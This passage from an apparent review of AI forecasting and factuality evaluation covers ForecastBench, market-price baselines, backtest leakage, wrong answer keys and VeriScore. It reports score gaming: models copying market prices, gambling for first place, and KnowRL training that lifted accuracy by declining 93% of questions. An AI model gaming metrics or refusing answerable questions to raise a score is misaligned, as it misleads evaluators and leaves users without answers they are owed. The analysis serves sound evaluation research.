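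Agreement among the three copies was weaker evidence than it may seem, because copies of one model can share a habit that a vote among them can't correct. The Gemini models tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source, so on their own they would have annulled nothing.

Errors in resolution shift the best forecast, as with any proxy that replaces the outcome. If a resolver flips 2% of answers at random, the best forecast for an event that is certain to happen becomes 98%. Under the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, a forecaster who states 100% receives an infinite penalty if that answer is flipped. Paleka and colleagues show that, with such errors, keeping forecasts away from 0% and 100% can score better than stating one's real probability.

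Flipped answers do less harm when an evaluator only wants to rank models. On the 1,499 questions, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 and OpenAI's GPT-5 had 0.149. A flip raises the score of a 0.1 forecast from 0.01 to 0.81, so flipping 2% of such questions would add 0.016 to the average. That is about the gap between the two models, but both averages would rise by roughly the same amount. The errors would distort the ranking if one model shared the resolver's misreadings. This is a possible concern here because Gemini 3 Pro was both the best forecaster and the main resolver.

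### Scoring open questions against the crowd

Resolution criteria give no grade until the event happens or the deadline passes. A prediction market gives a number immediately. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60%. Other platforms, such as Metaculus, combine their users' probability estimates. Market prices and these combined estimates are both *crowd forecasts*.

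*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, used crowd forecasts to grade forecasts on open questions. It poses two kinds of question. *Dataset questions*, such as whether a country will have more riots next month, come from templates applied to regularly published data. *Market questions* come from Polymarket, Metaculus and two similar platforms. Until a market question resolved, the original design scored each forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. After resolution, it used the ordinary Brier score instead.

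Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.9, but the crowd says 0.6. One model copies the crowd and another states 0.9.

| Forecast | Score against the crowd | Expected score against the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0 | 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.18 |
| 0.9 | (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 |

The copy gets a perfect provisional grade, although its expected error on the real outcome is twice as large. More generally, if the crowd's forecast is c, a forecast p gets the provisional score (p − c)², which is lowest at p = c whatever the evidence supports. A model that knows more than the crowd therefore gets a worse provisional grade whenever that knowledge moves its forecast away from c.

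Scoring against the crowd's number favours the worse of two forecasts only when the midpoint between the forecasts lies between the crowd's number and the well-founded one. Here the midpoint is 0.75, which lies between the crowd's 0.6 and the well-founded 0.9. If the crowd had said 0.8, scoring against it would have favoured the better forecast even though the crowd was wrong. Crowd scoring can therefore separate a poor model from a decent one, but it is unreliable for comparing models that are about as good as the crowd or better.

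Karger and colleagues defended the method by arguing that crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. Their benchmark also updated the provisional score every night, so the score of a model that stated 0.9 would recover as the crowd's forecast moved towards that number. This defence works for a question that resolves in a month, but on the nuclear claim the crowd might stay at the wrong number for decades. Evaluators who want an early signal without a crowd can test whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent, or use reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the forecasts of a skilled group.

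The original design also gave the crowd's number to models that failed to answer a market question. A model was therefore penalized at first for a considered disagreement with the crowd, but started with almost no error if it gave no forecast. The researchers acknowledged that this might look overgenerous, but they did not want anyone to gain an advantage just by collecting prices from the market websites.

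How much the crowd score distorts depends on how accurate the crowd is. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post that reanalyses ForecastBench's public data, calculated the market's Brier score on 3,175 resolved questions. The price on the day forecasts were due scored 0.0767, far better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Part of this accuracy comes from easy questions, since half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

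Prices can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) examined 6,272 play-money markets in which people asked about themselves and found that the prices overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. If an evaluator used such prices as truth, an accurate model would look too pessimistic.

### The market price as a measure of difficulty

In slides presented in April 2025, Karger and colleagues still described scoring forecasts against the crowd's forecast until a question resolved. By October 2025, ForecastBench was adjusting scores for question difficulty and using the Brier score of the market price to measure how difficult a market question was, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explained in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

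A model that answers only questions about near-certain events will have a low Brier score without much skill, and models released a year apart answer different questions. To make scores more comparable, ForecastBench subtracts the market's squared error on each question from the forecaster's. If the market price on the due date is 0.6, the forecast is 0.9 and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.16 = −0.15. If the event does not happen, it is 0.81 − 0.36 = 0.45. A forecast equal to the market price scores 0 either way.

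If 0.9 was the well-founded probability, the forecaster can expect an adjusted score of 0.9 × (−0.15) + 0.1 × 0.45 = −0.09, which is better than the copier's 0. The outcome now determines whether disagreeing with the market was wise, and the price is only a point of comparison.

Unresolved market questions no longer appear to count. Dominus reproduced the published market score of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, using only the 57 resolved market questions they had answered in 2024. The code that Dominus describes also compares forecasts with the price on the due date, not with a price that changes every night. In its posts from October 2025 and later, the institute describes scores that update as questions resolve, but it doesn't announce that crowd scoring has ended.

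Other benchmarks use prices to measure difficulty. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes the Prophet Arena benchmark, treats the market as a reference forecaster because the same event can be uncertain a week ahead and almost settled hours before it resolves. It excludes forecasts from the last three hours, which mostly depend on access to the latest news.

Subtracting the market's score doesn't by itself expose copying. *Beyond Brier*, a self-published preprint, points out that the subtracted number depends on the question, not the forecaster. If everyone answers the same questions, the subtraction shifts all the averages equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. It does create a natural zero, which shows whether a forecaster has improved on the market price.

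The public leaderboard doesn't show that zero because it converts the scores again, to the *Brier Index*. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced this index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* and defined it as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. For market questions, ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of the whole pool to a forecaster's adjusted score before converting it. In August 2026 the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173 and the pool's average difficulty was 0.0769, so their index was 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or about 75.6.

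The post that introduced the index called it strictly proper. A reader objected that for a single question it reduces to the distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction. The flaw is small in practice because ForecastBench takes the square root only after averaging over many questions, so one forecast hardly changes the slope of the square-root curve. The rankings are also the same as under the Brier score.

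The conversion also means that index values from different months cannot be compared, even for the same forecaster. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their adjusted score had not changed. Dominus attributes the fall to a 37% rise in the pool's average difficulty over the same period.

### Whether anyone beats the market

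Dominus used the natural zero to test all 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, drawing on 423,396 resolved forecasts. The test repeatedly drew random samples of each entry's questions to estimate how far luck alone could move its average adjusted score.

With so many tests, some entries will seem to beat the market by chance. Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the reported differences to 5%. After this correction, 442 of the 527 entries did worse than the market, and none did better.

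The test uses the price on the due date, although Dominus describes these entries as losing to the price they were shown. The price in the prompts was ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0843 instead of 0.0767. Some of the 442 may therefore have scored as well as the price they were shown. In a rougher comparison with the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying it.

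| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Best system, from the company Cassi AI | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Copy of the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, without the price | 51.5 |

The last two figures come from 30 runs in which the institute gave its baseline models the same questions with and without the price. Without it, they did little better than always saying 50%. Seeing the price improved their typical score by about 16 points, but repeating it unchanged would have improved the score by almost 3 more, so the models' own reasoning made the forecasts worse on average. These models had no search or other tools, so the result doesn't extend to the elaborate systems at the top of the table.

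In the institute's own account, Bastani and colleagues confirm that the market's Brier score sets the difficulty of market questions and that the displayed price is typically ten days old. They also found that GPT-4.5 copied market prices. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. The counts of 442 and 527 come only from Dominus's calculation.

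A smaller independent comparison gave similar results. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested several forecasting systems on 200 ForecastBench market questions from autumn 2025. All the systems could see the crowd's forecast. Murphy's own system scored 2.3 index points above the crowd. xAI's Grok 4.20 and a system called Foresight-32B, each scored on half of the questions, were 1.9 and 0.6 points below it, respectively. Chance could explain all three differences. On dataset questions, where there was no crowd forecast to copy, Murphy's system did clearly better than simple historical frequencies.

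Cassi's system and the superforecasters come closest to showing a real advantage. Without the correction for multiple tests, the probability of an edge as large as theirs arising by luck is 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures are fair for these two because others had publicly named both before the analysis. This argument is weak for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for already leading on much the same data. It is stronger for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start, but they answered only 57 of the resolved questions, all on one date.

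A price that almost nobody can beat is a good proxy on the questions where researchers have tested it. Those questions had active traders and resolved within about two years, so the result is little evidence of how accurate prices for 2100 are. Such a price also makes a high score ambiguous, because a system can reach 72 by looking up the current price instead of forecasting. Dominus says a system couldn't reach that score by copying, because no prompt contained the newer price, but a system with web access could find it.

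### The claim of parity with superforecasters

In the first ForecastBench results, which used forecasts from 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast had an overall Brier score of 0.096. The best language model scored 0.122, about the same as the median forecast of 500 members of the public. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. Cassi's system had the best overall score of any AI system and was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

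"Indistinguishable" means that a statistical test found no significant difference in accuracy. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. The other systems' p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but a small sample can produce them even when a real difference exists.

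The institute acknowledged several limits. The superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison with current systems relies on a chain of other models and the difficulty adjustment, and becomes less reliable with time. The margins of error overlap substantially, which fits parity better than AI superiority. Scores may also shift as more questions resolve. The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

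Eight days later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied with *Not So Fast*. It objected that AI systems which keep improving were being compared with a fixed set of human forecasts from July 2024, and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research on forecasting tournaments shows that teams do better. Karger and colleagues describe a somewhat more collaborative set-up, in which participants could see and discuss one another's forecasts and reasons halfway through a nine-day exercise. They still made only one set of final forecasts, so the objection about updating stands.

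In its reply, Good Judgment also raises doubts about what the market questions measure. The institute regards them as the better test of human-like skill because they often concern novel, one-off events. But Good Judgment notes that a system can approach some of them with a sports database, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Its earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, says that developers now know the templates and sources of the dataset questions, so they can prepare for a test that the superforecasters took without warning.

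The July announcement did not mention that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated almost perfectly with market prices. Good Judgment's most serious objection was that nobody had examined whether the top systems forecast independently or copied those prices. Dominus's analysis, which appeared four weeks later, partly addresses this. Cassi's index is about four points higher than copying the latest price would give, so pure copying does not explain it. Cassi could still start from the price and make small improvements. The superforecasters could have done the same, since their question sheets also showed a market price, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

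Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions. The system matched the market but did not beat it, and said its forecasts relied heavily on market data. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they put the probability of a cut at 100% and the market was in the low nineties. One such success is weak evidence of better judgement, because moving from 92% to 100% on a single correct call improves the Brier score by only 0.0064, and a forecaster who is wrong at 100% gets the worst possible score.

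Whether a system reads the market doesn't matter to someone who just wants good probabilities, but it matters a great deal to an evaluator who hopes to use the score as evidence about claims that have no market. A system whose skill lies in adjusting prices may be little help with such claims, and the evaluator can find this out only by testing it without prices.

### Backtesting and leaked answers

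Forecasting questions can take months or years to resolve, so researchers often *backtest* by asking a model about events whose outcomes are already known, while restricting it to information from before a chosen date. This works only if the model has no later information, and Paleka and colleagues list several ways this assumption fails.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was an open question in 2021, but an evaluator who includes it in a 2025 test already knows the outcome. Since the Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, a model that knows the year of the test can infer that the answer is "no". Conversely, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" could have resolved early only as "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10%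 in another were trivial for the same reason. They propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be verified by the date of the test.

Questions that researchers write from news articles after the event have a related weakness, because the articles mostly report things that happened. One dataset includes a question on whether a body would be found in a trash can on a named block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened, so a forecaster can guess the answer from the question alone. On a set of yes-or-no questions made from news stories, even weak classifiers used such clues to reach over 80% accuracy.

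Search engines leak information too. They let users limit results by date, but websites often update a page without changing its displayed date, and an old article can carry a sidebar with current headlines. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the 2024 winner of the Nobel Peace Prize with a date limit of September 2024, they found a page dated January that mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October.

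Even when a page is correctly dated, its search rank can reveal information about later events. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned articles about American electoral procedure near the top. The date acquired this meaning only with the attack on the US Capitol in 2021, so the search engine had used later knowledge to rank old pages. Filtering out pages that mention later events does not fix this. It can also inflate the model's score, because a page that now has the right answer may earlier have contained a misleading prediction, and the filter keeps the model from seeing it.

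A model's training data may also cover events after its published *knowledge cutoff*, the date when the data supposedly end. Developers publish this date to inform users, not to guarantee a clean test. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it did not know when Presidents Biden and Xi had met that November. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. They caution that the model might have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a meeting. A model's release date is a safer limit, but using it leaves fewer usable questions.

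Later benchmarks have adopted some of these precautions. *CruxBench* (2026) avoids general search engines and uses a news archive with reliable publication times. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) confines models to an archive of material published before the forecast date. Murphy combined date limits on searches and data with a model that screens the results and a block on websites that contain the answers. A second model checked what had passed and flagged later information in 1.5% of the search results. A system that reads dozens of pages per question may still encounter a leak on a substantial share of questions, and one leaked page can be enough to reveal the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the field, does not accept backtests as conclusive evidence that AI systems match superforecasters, partly because many of the papers acknowledge leaks.

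ForecastBench avoids these leaks by asking only about events that have not happened yet, but it does not avoid what Paleka and colleagues call piggybacking. Many market questions have been open for years, so the crowd's forecasts may be in a model's training data or available through search. Claiming that the model matches the crowd is then circular. Paleka and colleagues recommend that benchmarks give every model the market price and measure only the improvement on it, which is similar to Dominus's natural zero.

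Questions about the real future also leave room for gambling, because many outcomes depend on the same few events. Suppose a benchmark in 2024 contains many questions about policies that have a 90% chance of adoption if one party wins the presidency and a 10% chance if the other does, and the election is a toss-up. An honest forecaster says 50% on each and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler assumes that the first party will win and says 90% on each. The gambler's expected score is 0.09 if that party wins and 0.73 if it loses, an average of 0.41.

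The honest forecast scores much better on average, but the gambler's beats it half the time. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it makes honesty the best strategy only for people who want the best expected score, and someone who wants first place may do better by gambling. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning. If developers submit dozens of systems that happen to lean in different directions, a lucky one will tend to top the leaderboard even if nobody gambles on purpose. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing each system from several starting dates, so that no single election decides every score.

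## Grading factual claims by answer keys and retrieved evidence

Most factual claims that language models make are about the past or present, such as an artist's date of birth or a minor politician's career. Evaluators grade these claims against what people have already written down, rather than against an eventual outcome as with forecasts. For short answers, they usually use an *answer key*, a stored set of reference answers. For longer responses, software searches an encyclopedia or the web for evidence about each claim.

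### How a short-form test works

SimpleQA, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, contains 4,326 questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno, according to the key). Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe how they arrived at each reference answer:

1. A question writer composed a question and an answer, and linked to a web page that supported the answer.
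2. The writer tried the question on four OpenAI models and kept it only if at least one of them answered wrongly.
3. A second person answered the question without seeing the first answer.
4. The researchers dropped the question if the two answers differed, if the second person thought the answer disputable or likely to change, or if all the supporting pages came from one website.

A second language model judges each answer. It receives the question, the key and the answer, and marks the answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". A correct answer must contain everything in the key and contradict none of it. One question is which Dutch player scored in a World Cup match against Argentina, and the key is Wout Weghorst. An answer that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect. Wei and colleagues read 300 of the judge's decisions and disagreed with only two,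 so the comparison with the key seems reliable for answers this short.

However, the judge cannot check the key. If the key is wrong, the judge marks true answers as incorrect and any answer that repeats the mistake as correct.

Google's FACTS Leaderboard includes a similar test called FACTS Parametric, with 2,104 questions. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, started from questions that many users had shown interest in. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed an answer to each using a search engine. The researchers kept a question only if a Wikipedia page among the search results supported the proposed answer and five other models, answering from memory, all failed to give it. Three people then checked each remaining answer. They had to rate it "inaccurate" if reliable sources contradicted it, if they found no support for it online, or if sources disagreed. If an answer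 was rated inaccurate, the researchers discarded the question unless a simple correction could fix it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades the answers, and Google's models compete on the leaderboard. Cheng and colleagues compared its grades with those of a panel of models from three companies, and the ranking stayed the same. Their judge can also label an answer "unknown" when the match with the key is unclear.

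TruthfulQA, an older benchmark with 817 questions, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) report that its creators wrote the statements themselves and had non-experts label them. They argue that common sense can therefore settle any dispute about the labels.

None of these tests would include the claim about the 1612 village meeting. SimpleQA requires a supporting web page and an indisputable answer, and FACTS Parametric requires a Wikipedia page. Excluding such questions keeps models from losing marks for truths that nobody can document, but it also means a high score is evidence only of accuracy on well-documented facts.

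### Wrong answer keys

Wei and colleagues estimated how often SimpleQA's key is wrong by having a third person answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The judge marked 56 of these answers as incorrect, and the researchers examined each one. The judge was mistaken in 15 cases, the person's answer was incomplete in 7, and it contradicted the person's own source in 6. The other 28 revealed a problem with the question or the key, which gives an error rate of about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one about the distance between two cities that didn't specify driving or flying. Others had conflicting sources. For example, Wikipedia and the History Channel's website give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

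This method finds an error only when the third person disagrees with the key. It misses the error if all three people relied on the same mistaken page, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. Requiring a second website doesn't help if that website copied from Wikipedia. The true error rate could therefore be higher than 3%.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned the benchmark and reduced it to 1,000 questions. Many of the original questions were near-duplicates, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. After removing these and balancing the topics, the researchers had 1,218 questions left, and used models with search access to look for conflicting sources. They removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had more than one supported answer, and 44 whose sources did not agree on a number to within 5%. These 145 questions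 are about 12% of the 1,218, four times the original estimate of the error rate. The two figures measure somewhat different things, because sources can conflict even when the key is right. The researchers had also favoured questions that three leading models answered wrongly before they made this check, which may have raised the 12% figure, because good models sometimes fail a question when its key is wrong.

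Keys can also be too exact. The original judge required numbers to match the key to the last significant figure. When a model answered that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, the judge marked it incorrect because the key was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to each numerical key, in this case from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. Adding ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the continued training of large models, still used the cleaned benchmark in August 2026.

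Auditors found a much higher error rate in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that its makers chose because leading models could not answer them. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds software for searching scientific literature, used one of its own search agents and independent experts to audit the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later found an error rate of 18% in its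 own check.

The audit has the same limitation as the key, since a published paper that contradicts an official answer may itself be wrong. But even an error rate of 18% is high enough to affect how people should read the scores. If 29% of the keys are wrong, a model that knows every true answer will score about 71%, and a model that scores 90% must be repeating some of the key's mistakes, perhaps because it saw the key during training.

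Choosing questions that models fail makes such errors more common. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and get 5% of the keys wrong, and that leading models correctly answer 90% of the correctly keyed questions but never match a wrong key. If the exam makers keep only the questions that the models fail, they keep 95 of the 950 correctly keyed questions and all 50 of the wrongly keyed ones. More than a third of the exam (50 of 145 questions) then has a wrong key. With better models, the share would be higher. An evaluator who knows the error rate can correct an average score for it, but not the mark on a particular answer.

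### How a long-form metric works

Accurate short answers don't guarantee accurate long ones. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions, both separately and as part of longer requests. A model might give Einstein's birth date correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong when writing about his life. Wei and colleagues had left open whether models that are accurate in short answers are also accurate in long ones. This result suggests that evaluators need to grade long responses directly.

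The usual method is to split a response into short claims, retrieve evidence for each one, and ask a language model whether the evidence supports the claim. FActScore, a metric from 2023, does this for biographies, using evidence from Wikipedia. SAFE, from 2024, covers other subjects and uses Google Search. It also rewrites vague claims to make sense on their own and tries to discard irrelevant ones.

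*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) identifies problems with the first step, extracting claims. Both older metrics extract everything in a response, including opinions and figures of speech. They can also count one sentence several times. SAFE split a description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. VeriScore extracts only claims that describe an event or a state, and skips advice, opinions and fiction. Raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements.

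VeriScore then enters each claim into Google Search and collects up to ten results. The claim "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California", for example, has three parts: the founding, the year and the place. The results support the claim only if they back all three parts and contradict none. They contradict the claim if they contradict any part. The outcome is inconclusive if the results leave a part unsettled or conflict on one.

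Suppose a response contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them. Three scores summarise the result:

- *Precision* is P = S/T, the share of claims that are supported.
- *Recall at K* is R = min(1, S/K), where K is the number of supported claims needed for full marks.
- *F1 at K* is 2PR/(P + R), the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

With K = 20, three biographies of the same person might score as follows.

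| Biography | Supported claims / all claims | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1 at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe sentence | 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Short and careful | 9 / 12 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Long and loose | 20 / 40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The single sentence would rank first on precision alone, but the longest biography ranks first on F1 at K = 20, although half of its claims lack support. At K = 9, the careful biography scores 0.86 and ranks above the longest one, which stays at 0.67.

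Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models they test. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that the number of claims models usually make does not determine how many facts a good answer needs. They instead retrieve documents about the question, extract a list of facts from them, weight each fact by importance, and measure how many the response covers. This sets the target independently of the tested models, but recall then depends on which documents the search returns.

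Splitting responses into claims seems to help detect errors. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) added errors to correct answers in four steps of increasing severity. In one example, the date of the Declaration of Independence changed from 4 July to 5 August 1776, and in the last version the colonies had escaped Spanish rule. Methods that compared individual claims with a reference answer tracked the increasing severity better than a judge that graded the whole response at once. But every added error contradicted a known reference, so the test does not show how these methods handle a true claim that lacks evidence.

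### Unsupported claims and false claims

A *supported claim* is one that the retrieved evidence appears to back, whether or not it is true. An unsupported claim may also be true. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with the search results retrieved for them. The evidence supported 176 claims (55%), contradicted 9 (2.8%), and was inconclusive for the other 135 (42%), mostly because the results left some part of the claim unaddressed. Since so few claims were contradicted, VeriScore combines contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category.

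The choice greatly affects how to interpret a precision of 55%. Even if every supported claim is true and every contradicted claim is false, the share of true claims could be anywhere from 55% to 97%, depending on how many of the 135 inconclusive claims are true. Jafari and colleagues report the two kinds of unsupported claim separately, but their precision score gives no credit for either. For all six models and all three sets of prompts they tested, claims without support were the largest group, and contradicted claims were much rarer.

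VeriScore filters out content it classes as unverifiable, but it would not filter out the village claim. "More than 40 people attended a village meeting in 1612" describes an event, so VeriScore would extract it, find nothing about the meeting and label the claim unsupported. It would give the same label to "40 people or fewer attended". A grader that counts unsupported claims as false would therefore mark both the claim and its denial as false, although on the realist view one of them must be true.

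The grade for the claim about the senator's private expectations would depend on press coverage. If no reporter wrote about them, the claim would count as unsupported. If several newspapers printed an aide's guess that the senator expected to lose, it would probably count as supported, whatever the senator thought.

When developers use such labels for training, a model is not rewarded for being right about poorly documented subjects. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* proves a related result about a grader that lacks the resources to check a plausible answer. The grader has the same information whether the answer is true or invented, so it gives the same reward, and training on that reward cannot teach a model to give the answer only when it is true. The paper's definition of honesty also requires a model to abstain when a question has no answer or when the answer exists but is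 unknown, so a model that guessed the village attendance correctly would count as dishonest.

### Naming the sources and the date

Bashlovkina and colleagues measure *trusted source alignment*, a model's tendency to agree with publishers the evaluator has chosen to trust, on questions where the truth is uncertain or controversial. They use this name to distinguish agreement from truth, and note that trusted publishers also make mistakes, so a model can agree with them and be wrong.

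The dataset contains 20,871 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed. The publishers of the reviews had all signed the code of principles of the International Fact-Checking Network, which assesses its members every year. The fact-checkers rated 60% of the claims "false" and 8% "true". The main test leaves out the other 32%, which were mixtures, satire, outdated truths and similar cases. For each claim, the model receives the date and country of the review and must judge whether the claim is true, for example whether writing on an Indian banknote makes it invalid.

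Because most of the remaining claims are false, a model that always answered "no" would agree with the fact-checkers 88% of the time. The researchers therefore used *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on claims rated true and its accuracy on claims rated false. Always answering "no" scores 50% on this measure. The smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 scored 51%, because it also rejected 95% of the true claims. The largest version scored 80%.

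Under this name, a low score clearly means that the model often disagrees with these fact-checkers. A reader who distrusts a particular publisher can discount its verdicts. SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric also depend on chosen sources, above all Wikipedia, but readers can learn this only by studying how the researchers made the answer keys.

A Japanese benchmark goes further by recording the date and permitted sources for each label. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, took 85 questions about misleading information that circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether it costs money to call an ambulance. They collected two answers to each question from a pool of eleven language models and split the answers into 1,913 claims. Every label refers to a stated date because the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time. A claim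 about who runs a company, for instance, can become false when its leadership changes.

Before searching, the researchers fixed a list of 1,397 web domains to use as sources. The list includes government, university and company sites, newspapers, and sites that Japanese Wikipedia often cites in certain subject areas. They excluded two fact-checking sites because these might already give a verdict on the claim. Three annotators read the pages the search found, chose a label and recorded the passage that justified it. The work cost about $7.50 per claim.

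| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 929 | 48.6% |
| Refuted | 250 | 13.1% |
| Not enough information | 559 | 29.2% |
| Cannot be true or false (opinions, for example) | 175 | 9.1% |

Keeping "not enough information" as a separate label lets readers see how much the estimated share of true claims depends on the unsettled ones. Excluding the last row, the evidence supports 53% of the claims. If the labels on the settled claims are right, between 53% and 86% of all the claims are true. Among the settled claims, 79% are supported. A metric that counted unsupported claims as false would give only the 53% figure.

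Annotators had at least one permitted page to read for all but two of the claims, so the "not enough information" label usually means that relevant-looking pages did not settle the question. The benchmark also resolves disagreements in favour of evidence, so a claim counts as supported if one annotator finds support and the other two find nothing. Two further annotators relabelled 50 claims from the recorded passages, and all three sets of labels agreed for 94% of them. This agreement shows that people read the passages in the same way, but it does not show whether the first annotators found the right passages.

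The researchers then tested six language models as fact-checkers. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, and only a quarter of the claims were direct answers. An average over all claims therefore understates the error rate on the claims that matter most to the person asking. The differences between models tripled when the models had to find the right source themselves instead of reading a passage chosen for them.

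### Training models to score well

Developers also use these metrics as rewards, in the hope that training for a high factuality score will make a model more truthful. In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, published the first independent attempt to reproduce five such methods:

- FLAME trains a model to prefer responses with a higher share of supported claims.
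- FactAlign labels whole responses and single sentences as desirable or undesirable, according to their support.
- KnowRL rewards correct short answers, and gives a smaller reward for declining to answer.
- FactGRPO rewards a model mainly for the share of its claims that VeriScore finds supported.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows an answer and rewards it for answering or refusing accordingly.

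The researchers first repeated each experiment as its developers had described it, but could not fully reproduce any of them. FLAME made biographies more factual, but the researchers could not reproduce its developers' finding that it does not reduce helpfulness. A judge preferred its responses to those of a conventionally trained model in 38% of comparisons, compared with the published 51%. The released version of FactAlign scored 2.7 points higher than its starting model, but a version that the researchers trained themselves, without part of the original training data, scored 2.6 points lower.

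KnowRL shows how a score can rise while a model gets less useful. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the released model's accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, roughly as published. But this accuracy counts only the questions the model answers, and training had increased the share it declines from 10% to 93%. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

To compare the methods fairly, Amatya and colleagues then applied all five to one model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested it on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, all of TruthfulQA, 495 requests for biographies and 253 general requests for factual information. GPT-4o graded the short answers and VeriScore graded the long ones.

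| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy | Claims per biography | Biography precision | General precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.4% | 41.6% | 27.6 | 0.351 | 0.618 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 42.4% | 23.5 | 0.338 | 0.621 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 43.5% | 27.1 | 0.343 | 0.598 |
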